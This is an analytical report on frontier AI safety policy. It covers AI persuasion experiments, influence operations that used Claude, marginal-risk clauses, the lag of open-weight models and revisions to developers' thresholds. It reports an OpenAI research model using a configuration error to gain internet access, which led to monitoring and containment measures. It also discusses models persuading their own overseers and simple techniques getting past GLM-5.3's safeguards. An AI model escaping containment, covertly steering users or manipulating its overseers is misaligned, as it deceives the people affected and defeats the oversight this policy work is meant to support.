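Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among people who heard the argument because of the instruction, hearing it in passing during a conversation about something else had an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of a full, open conversation about it.

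Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade them would risk losing customers and getting caught. The experiment may still understate the danger, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade.

How much persuasion can shift a vote depends heavily on reach, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an actor gets 2% of voters in a referendum to have an open conversation that raises their support by 21 points. Support in the whole electorate rises by 0.42 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. If the effect then fades as much as it did in the comparison with human experts, only 0.06 points remain. To gain a full point after that much fading, the actor would need to reach about a third of the electorate with such conversations. Opponents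 using the same tools could cancel out some of the gain.

Few people start conversations with chatbots about elections or voting. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that these topics came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. This share could rise as people rely more on chatbots.

### What influence operations did with Claude

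Most of the operations Anthropic found used AI to write and organise propaganda, not to talk with the people they wanted to persuade. Its September report describes nine cases and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. It gave the same rating to a Turkish company's election-manipulation platform, which was aimed mainly at Malaysia and had about a thousand fake accounts. It put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast the operation's material every day.

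AI made propaganda cheaper to produce, but across the nine cases, the content reached the most real people where state media distributed it to their existing audiences.

Such operations can probably achieve more than this evidence shows. Anthropic stopped several of them before they could build an audience, and it has to rely on outside sources to learn what happens to content after it leaves Claude. One actor came closer to the experiments by cloning a real activist's account and using it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Deceiving a few well-chosen people could do serious harm without changing public opinion.

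### The missing step to severe harm

No experiment or case described here shows harm on the scale that safety frameworks address. If AI changed the result of an election, any deaths or economic damage would depend on what the new government did. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to test whether persuasion leads to it, so their experiments use small donations and fictional investments.

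Some of the harm might never occur as a single event. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on expert persuaders, warn that influence could become concentrated in whoever has the most persuasive AI, or in the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. This could do lasting damage to a democracy, but it would be hard to tell when the damage had become severe. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

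The audience is much less of an obstacle when the target is one person, such as an engineer with access to model weights or an employee who checks a model for misbehaviour. The persuasion may need to last only a few minutes. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). These dangers fit well in threat models for cyberattacks and sabotage, but developers have to test for them there. Conversations with strangers about public policy are weak evidence of how a model would influence its own overseers.

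### How Google states a threshold

A threshold for persuasion is harder to define than one for weapons, which can name a task that someone either completes or fails. Persuasion is also a skill that can help a doctor, a charity or a fraudster. OpenAI's old High level compared a model's persuasiveness to that of a "country-wide change agent". AI has now beaten world-champion debaters in text, but a change agent also has followers, public trust and airtime, which no test of a model's conversations can measure.

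A model reaches Google's threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and must reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Requiring a change in behaviour as well as belief is sensible because beliefs predict behaviour poorly. But Google still treats the threshold as exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially", and DeepMind's experiments can't show how large an effect would lead to severe harm.

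Google's wording also seems to leave out people who read an AI-written article or hear an AI-written radio script, because they never interact with the model. DeepMind's study doesn't assess AI as a tool for producing propaganda, which was the main use of AI in the operations Anthropic found. To cover that use, a developer would have to track how many people such content reaches after release. Velez and colleagues also suggest that outsiders regularly audit chatbots' answers, which could reveal when a company has begun steering its users.

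## Whether risks that rival models already pose should count

Safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same ability elsewhere without them. For example, a propagandist who can download a persuasive model doesn't need to get around a large company's usage rules, and the same problem arises with weapons and cyberattacks. A developer therefore has to decide whether to judge its model by absolute risk or by marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what other available models already pose.

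Whether a company measures absolute or marginal risk can change its decision to release a model. Suppose criminals would use the company's model to do $500 million of damage a year, but without it they would use a rival's model and do $480 million. The absolute risk is $500 million a year and the marginal risk is $20 million. A company that accepts up to $100 million a year would withhold the model if it measured absolute risk, but release it if it measured marginal risk.

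### Three clauses on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave room for marginal risk in their frameworks, on different terms.

| Developer | What it may take into account | What this may change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that kind of ability | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
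| Google | The abilities and safeguards of other public models | Whether Google accepts the remaining risk of misuse from an external release | None specific to rivals |
| Anthropic | The risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose | Whether Anthropic goes ahead although the risk from the whole industry is high | A published analysis, with approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |

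OpenAI's clause has the strictest factual requirements. The rival must already have acted, a forecast is not enough, and OpenAI must share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgment, so a milder form of the same reasoning could affect a release without any announcement.

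Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It applies this reasoning to misuse but doesn't list it for AI research automation or misalignment. For every kind of risk, though, Google can accept security below its recommended level if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that rule, none would ever have to reach the recommended level.

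Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. In that case it must also explain what benefits it sees in going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

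These clauses affect the response to a dangerous ability but not its definition. OpenAI still measures how much a model helps novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, regardless of what its rivals have released since. If it used the current market as its baseline, each new release would increase the help that the next model could give before it counted as dangerous.

OpenAI may have less freedom than its clause suggests. In the framework it must follow under California's law, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rule for accepting risk makes no exception for cases where a rival is careless. The clause may also change, since OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

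### The collective action argument

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It argues that the overall danger depends on several developers, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

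Security illustrates the problem. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen each year. The chance of at least one theft is about 67%. If one company spends heavily to cut its own chance to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 60%. If all five do so, it falls to 10%. A company that acts alone therefore pays the full cost of its own security for a small part of the possible benefit. Google similarly thinks some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

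The argument is weaker for safeguards that one company can put in place by itself. Anthropic did this with its ASL-3 protections. It also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so acting first can change what rivals do. Anthropic had less success with governments, which it had hoped would take over as the dangers became clearer.

Developers can also pause, at least briefly, and remain competitive. OpenAI reported that the security work behind its pauses in the summer of 2026 had caused great cost and delays to its research. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October its Astra model shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability. If OpenAI had paused for a year, it might have fallen far behind.

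### Five negligible risks

The objection to all such clauses is that each developer can cite another's model as a reason not to act, so none of them does. For example, five developers might each have a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. If each company's policy treats any increase below 0.25 points as negligible, all five can release their models without breaking their own rules. Together, the models would add one percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

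Marginal risk can miss the harm that several models cause together if an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% when no unprotected model is available and 1.1% when at least one is. Once five developers have released such models, each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would leave the chance at 1.1%, even though the five models together have made the attack 11 times as likely. A regulator deciding about all five at once would count the whole increase. This is a strong reason to publish absolute risk even when a company bases its decision on marginal risk.

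OpenAI's conditions deal with part of the problem. The first company to drop its safeguards can't use the clause, and a company that does use it can't let its safeguards become weaker than those of the rival it cites. But suppose one company's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and four others' stop 95%. If all four had the same clause, they could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the company at 50%. Only the condition about overall risk would restrict them.

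Whether a risk that rival models already pose should count depends on how many attackers would switch models. If a company's filters stop 95 of every 100 people seeking dangerous help, and 30 of those 95 then succeed with a rival's model, the filters have still stopped 65. Some people won't know about the other model, and others can't afford the hardware to run it. A company that dropped its filters because it treated the rival's model as a perfect substitute would lose that protection.

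A developer may also have helped create the existing risk it uses as a baseline. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI expects advanced abilities to spread quickly as techniques circulate and competitors adapt. A leading company's release may help a careless rival gain the same ability sooner, and a comparison with rival models on the day of release doesn't account for this effect.

### How long a safeguard buys

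The rivals that matter most here are *open-weight* models, because anyone can download their weights and remove their safeguards. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones therefore roughly measures how long a closed model's safeguards keep a capability out of general reach.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average lag in general ability of four months between January and May 2026.

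The lag on cyber ability looks longer. In October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI. It scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

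Raschka's 64-day figure is more useful than the 93 days for judging a safeguard. Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1, so Fable's filters kept that level of general ability from the public for only that long. The gap then grew to 93 days only because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29. Kimi also passed the score of the older Fable 5, so that model's filters had delayed public access to its level of ability by at most 148 days.

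Models with equal general scores may not be equally able to do harm. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. That implies a delay of about five months in cyber capability, more than twice the 64 days.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and about five months later GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but all failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the exact rates matter little when users can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether.

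The delay gave defenders with access to Mythos Preview a start of several months. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though finding a flaw doesn't fix it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that downloadable models had already made the question of restricting Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was still significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed American models.

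The same delay would probably help less against biological weapons. A software company can issue a fix within weeks, whereas vaccines and hospital capacity take much longer to prepare. An attacker whose project lasts two years could also start with a weak model and switch when somebody publishes a stronger one. The estimates above cover general and cyber ability, so the delay for biology could be shorter or longer.

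On these figures, a safeguard on a closed model keeps a given ability from general use for roughly two to seven months. By then its developer will usually have released a stronger model, with abilities that no open-weight model yet has. These new abilities can be substantial, since at the pace METR measured on software tasks, the length of task a model can handle roughly triples in six months. A developer can reasonably consider open-weight rivals when it reviews the filters on an older model, but they are a poor reason to loosen the filters on its newest one, because they can't yet do the same things.

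### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced part of its unconditional promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In August Anthropic concluded that none of its models had crossed it.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
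- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

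These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the collective action argument is about. The first lasts only as long as the company's lead, so a company three months ahead would have to delay for roughly three months at most. The second would not apply if nine competitors could show that they had contained the risk and a tenth could not.

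The commitment to delay takes effect only if Anthropic can establish what its competitors are doing. This reverses the burden of proof used for dangerous capabilities, where a developer adds safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic admits that it will often lack information about competitors and will have to use its best judgment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

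To verify the first commitment, a reviewer would have to know what competitors have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and public rankings can't show that. The reviewer would need records of large training runs, internal test results and some measure of how fast each company's research is moving. For the second commitment, the reviewer would have to judge every competitor's safety argument by the same standard and test whether the safeguards work as described. Chinese developers would also have to take part. The third is the easiest to check because outsiders can attack two public products and compare the results, although they would still have to ask the companies about cost.

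OpenAI's clause needs much of the same evidence, because it requires rigorous confirmation that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

Competitors are unlikely to show each other this material, but they could show it to an independent body that published only whether each condition held. METR's examination of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 suggests that one evaluator can work with several rivals, though it included no Chinese company. Anthropic would like governments to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete by lowering them.

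A body that reviews whether developers are being careful would matter most if other developers adopted Anthropic's second commitment. Each company would then have to stay careful for as long as the reviewer confirmed that the others were. Without a reviewer, every company could conclude in good faith that it lacked strong evidence about the others, and the commitment would not bind any of them.

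## When and how thresholds are revised

Even a commitment that outsiders can verify gives limited protection if the company that made it can rewrite it. Developers need to revise their policies as they learn more, and METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of safety frameworks. But a company learns most about a threshold when one of its models is close to crossing it, which is also when the company has most to gain from moving the threshold.

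### What starts a review, and who decides

Some reviews happen on a fixed schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year. Under EU rules, OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

Other reviews depend on how much models have improved. In October 2024, Anthropic decided to do a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of improvements made after a model's initial training. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, the rise would take less than four months. The current policy has no such figure and relies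 on Anthropic's judgment of whether a model is significantly more capable.

Incidents and monitoring after release can show that a threat model was incomplete. Anthropic raised a risk rating after it found a gap in its biological filters, and the Hugging Face break-in was one of OpenAI's reasons for rewriting its framework. Outside readers sometimes prompt changes too. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy that readers had questioned.

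At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework to the company's leadership, as it does with recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Under Google's February 2025 framework, internal councils approved the response to an alert, and one of them periodically reviewed how the company was carrying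 out the framework. None of these companies needs an outsider's consent to change a threshold.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its changes. Its log covers eight revisions since September 2023, four of which came within 134 days of version 3.0. The log doesn't label changes as tighter or looser, so some entries below could reasonably go in another column.

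| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Self-replication threshold became a checkpoint; longer gaps between tests | "Safety level" now refers only to safeguards | No model had reached a dangerous threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two | Two months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 |
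| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Security standard excluded more kinds of insider | – | Eight days before Anthropic applied that standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, public safety goals, sabotage threshold | No implied promise to pause; no entry-level AI research threshold | Company plans separated from advice to the industry | Anthropic found the entry-level threshold hard to rule out |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | – | Meaning of doubled AI progress; freedom to pause | Most autonomy tests had been saturated since February |
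| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review and must approve reviewers | – | – | No threshold changed |
| 3.3, May 2026 | – | Novel weapons threshold requires replacing experts | Terminology | Weeks before an unclear result for Mythos 5 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose redactions | AI research threshold excludes steady progress; fewer staff see full reports | Several reviewers can divide up a report | A week before the cut-off date of the August Risk Report |

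In October 2024, Anthropic loosened some rules that it had just failed to meet. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin, which was set at six times more effective computing power, and it dropped that figure. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. Those are good reasons, but Anthropic should still expect suspicion because it changed the rules after breaking them.

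The May 2025 change was short, and Anthropic called it minor. The ASL-3 security standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision also removed the requirement to protect against other sophisticated insiders and anyone else a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first had to meet the standard.

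On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had reached the entry-level AI research threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports cover much of the same material. It therefore kept doing much of the analysis but was no longer obliged to show that the risk was acceptable.

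Clarifying a threshold can also raise it. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which sets a higher threshold.

In February, Anthropic limited its threshold for novel weapons to those that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July text lowers the bar for harm to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, but requires much more of the model.

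Until early 2025, some of Anthropic's changes to its thresholds made them easier to cross and others made them harder. In 2026 most of the changes made a threshold harder to cross, while most of the tightening concerned reporting and review. A company evading its own rules would produce this pattern, but an honest one might too, because staff often discover that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it to a borderline model.

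### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adopted the first version of its framework on December 18, 2023, and rewrote it in April 2025. When it removed persuasion from the framework, its recent models were one level below the rating that would have barred their release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An unnamed safety researcher outside the company thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release.

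Google published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels but dropped a threshold for models that could acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September and the lower Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. Adding a lower level is the easiest revision to trust, because the company can't use it to avoid a response that the higher level already requires.

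### Learning or evasion?

Defenders of revision argue that the early thresholds were guesses, and Anthropic treated its self-replication threshold partly as a placeholder. A company that kept such a threshold just to stay consistent could focus on the wrong danger.

Williams and Freund also defend dropping the implied promise to pause, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not implement adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause about careless competitors, which would give it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments "that won't be followed in practice".

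The escape clause strengthens Williams and Freund's argument, because the promise had never been unconditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that some now trust its commitments less. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return.

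Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz object that rewriting a threshold as a model nears it defeats the purpose of committing beforehand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the original idea, in which a company specifies thresholds and safeguards in advance and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. If the company can change the threshold at that point, it again faces the commercial pressure that the commitment was meant to counter.

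The honesty argument is a better reason to abandon an unrealistic promise than to redefine a dangerous ability. A company that pauses might lose its place at the frontier, but it has much less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold if no pause has to follow. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0 was that the old penalties had discouraged it from declaring a crossing. With lower penalties, Anthropic should have found it easier to leave its definitions alone, but it changed two of them within five months. It may have found real faults in them, but a crossing still has consequences, such as drawing attention to weak security or, for AI research, possibly requiring outside review.

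### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's changes in the second half of 2026 mostly tightened its practices, but it made them after incidents had occurred. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

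Before the break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, so some tests and training runs that used tools were not monitored. The new system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

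Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models. Axios also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had to go through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, which raised doubts about who would maintain the company's threat models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

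Despite the August changes, there was another failure in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. On October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, with no internet access for frontier training.

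On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, models work in isolated environments, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but under the August procedure staff could take an hour to detect and assess a problem before giving that order. OpenAI has removed part of this delay by stopping a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

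The reviews address a weakness in the Preparedness Framework, which covered what a model could do more than where it was running. But OpenAI introduced these rules while it was still using the old framework's capability levels. It can probably change the rules easily until it writes them into a framework that it must legally follow.

### Rules for changing the rules

Several rules would help outsiders distinguish learning from evasion, but only some are in force.

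| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Publish each change and the reasons for it | Anthropic's change log, California's law and the EU's Code of Practice |
| Give notice before a looser threshold takes effect | Not required by Anthropic, California or the EU Code |
| Get approval from an outside body | Not required; Anthropic's board only has to consult the Trust |
| Judge current models by the old wording as well | Not required, though a company can disclose enough for readers to do it |
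| Have outsiders check compliance regularly | Anthropic's yearly procedural review; audits in Illinois from 2028 |

California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks, and to send the new version to the AI Office. These rules let outsiders criticise a change, but usually after the company has started using it. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its framework, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, where readers most need help finding what was removed.

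A notice period would have mattered for at least two of Anthropic's revisions. If the company had been required to wait 60 days before a revision took effect, the insiders it excluded from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 would still have been covered when it first applied the standard. It would also have had to judge Mythos 5 by whether the model could "significantly help" make novel weapons. The August 2026 Risk Report would have used the earlier AI research threshold, but the result would probably have been the same, because Anthropic believed AI had less than doubled the speed of its research.

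The disadvantage is that a company would have to keep a faulty threshold for two more months. It could limit this delay by letting stricter rules take effect at once and delaying only looser ones. Some revisions, such as the change to the novel weapons threshold, are stricter in some respects and looser in others. A workable rule would be to apply the notice period if any current or planned model would trigger a response under the old wording but not under the new one.

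Judging each model by both the old and new wordings of a threshold would take less work, because the company could use mostly the same evidence. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos 5, when it reported a finding that mattered mainly under the old wording. A formal rule would require the company to state both results, so that readers could notice the difference without knowing the old wording.

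Requiring outside approval would offer more protection, but someone would have to decide who gives that approval. Anthropic could start by requiring the Trust's consent to loosen thresholds. A threshold shared between companies would be harder for any one of them to change. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would change as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check. The companies would also need to agree on who could change the limits and what evidence a change would require.
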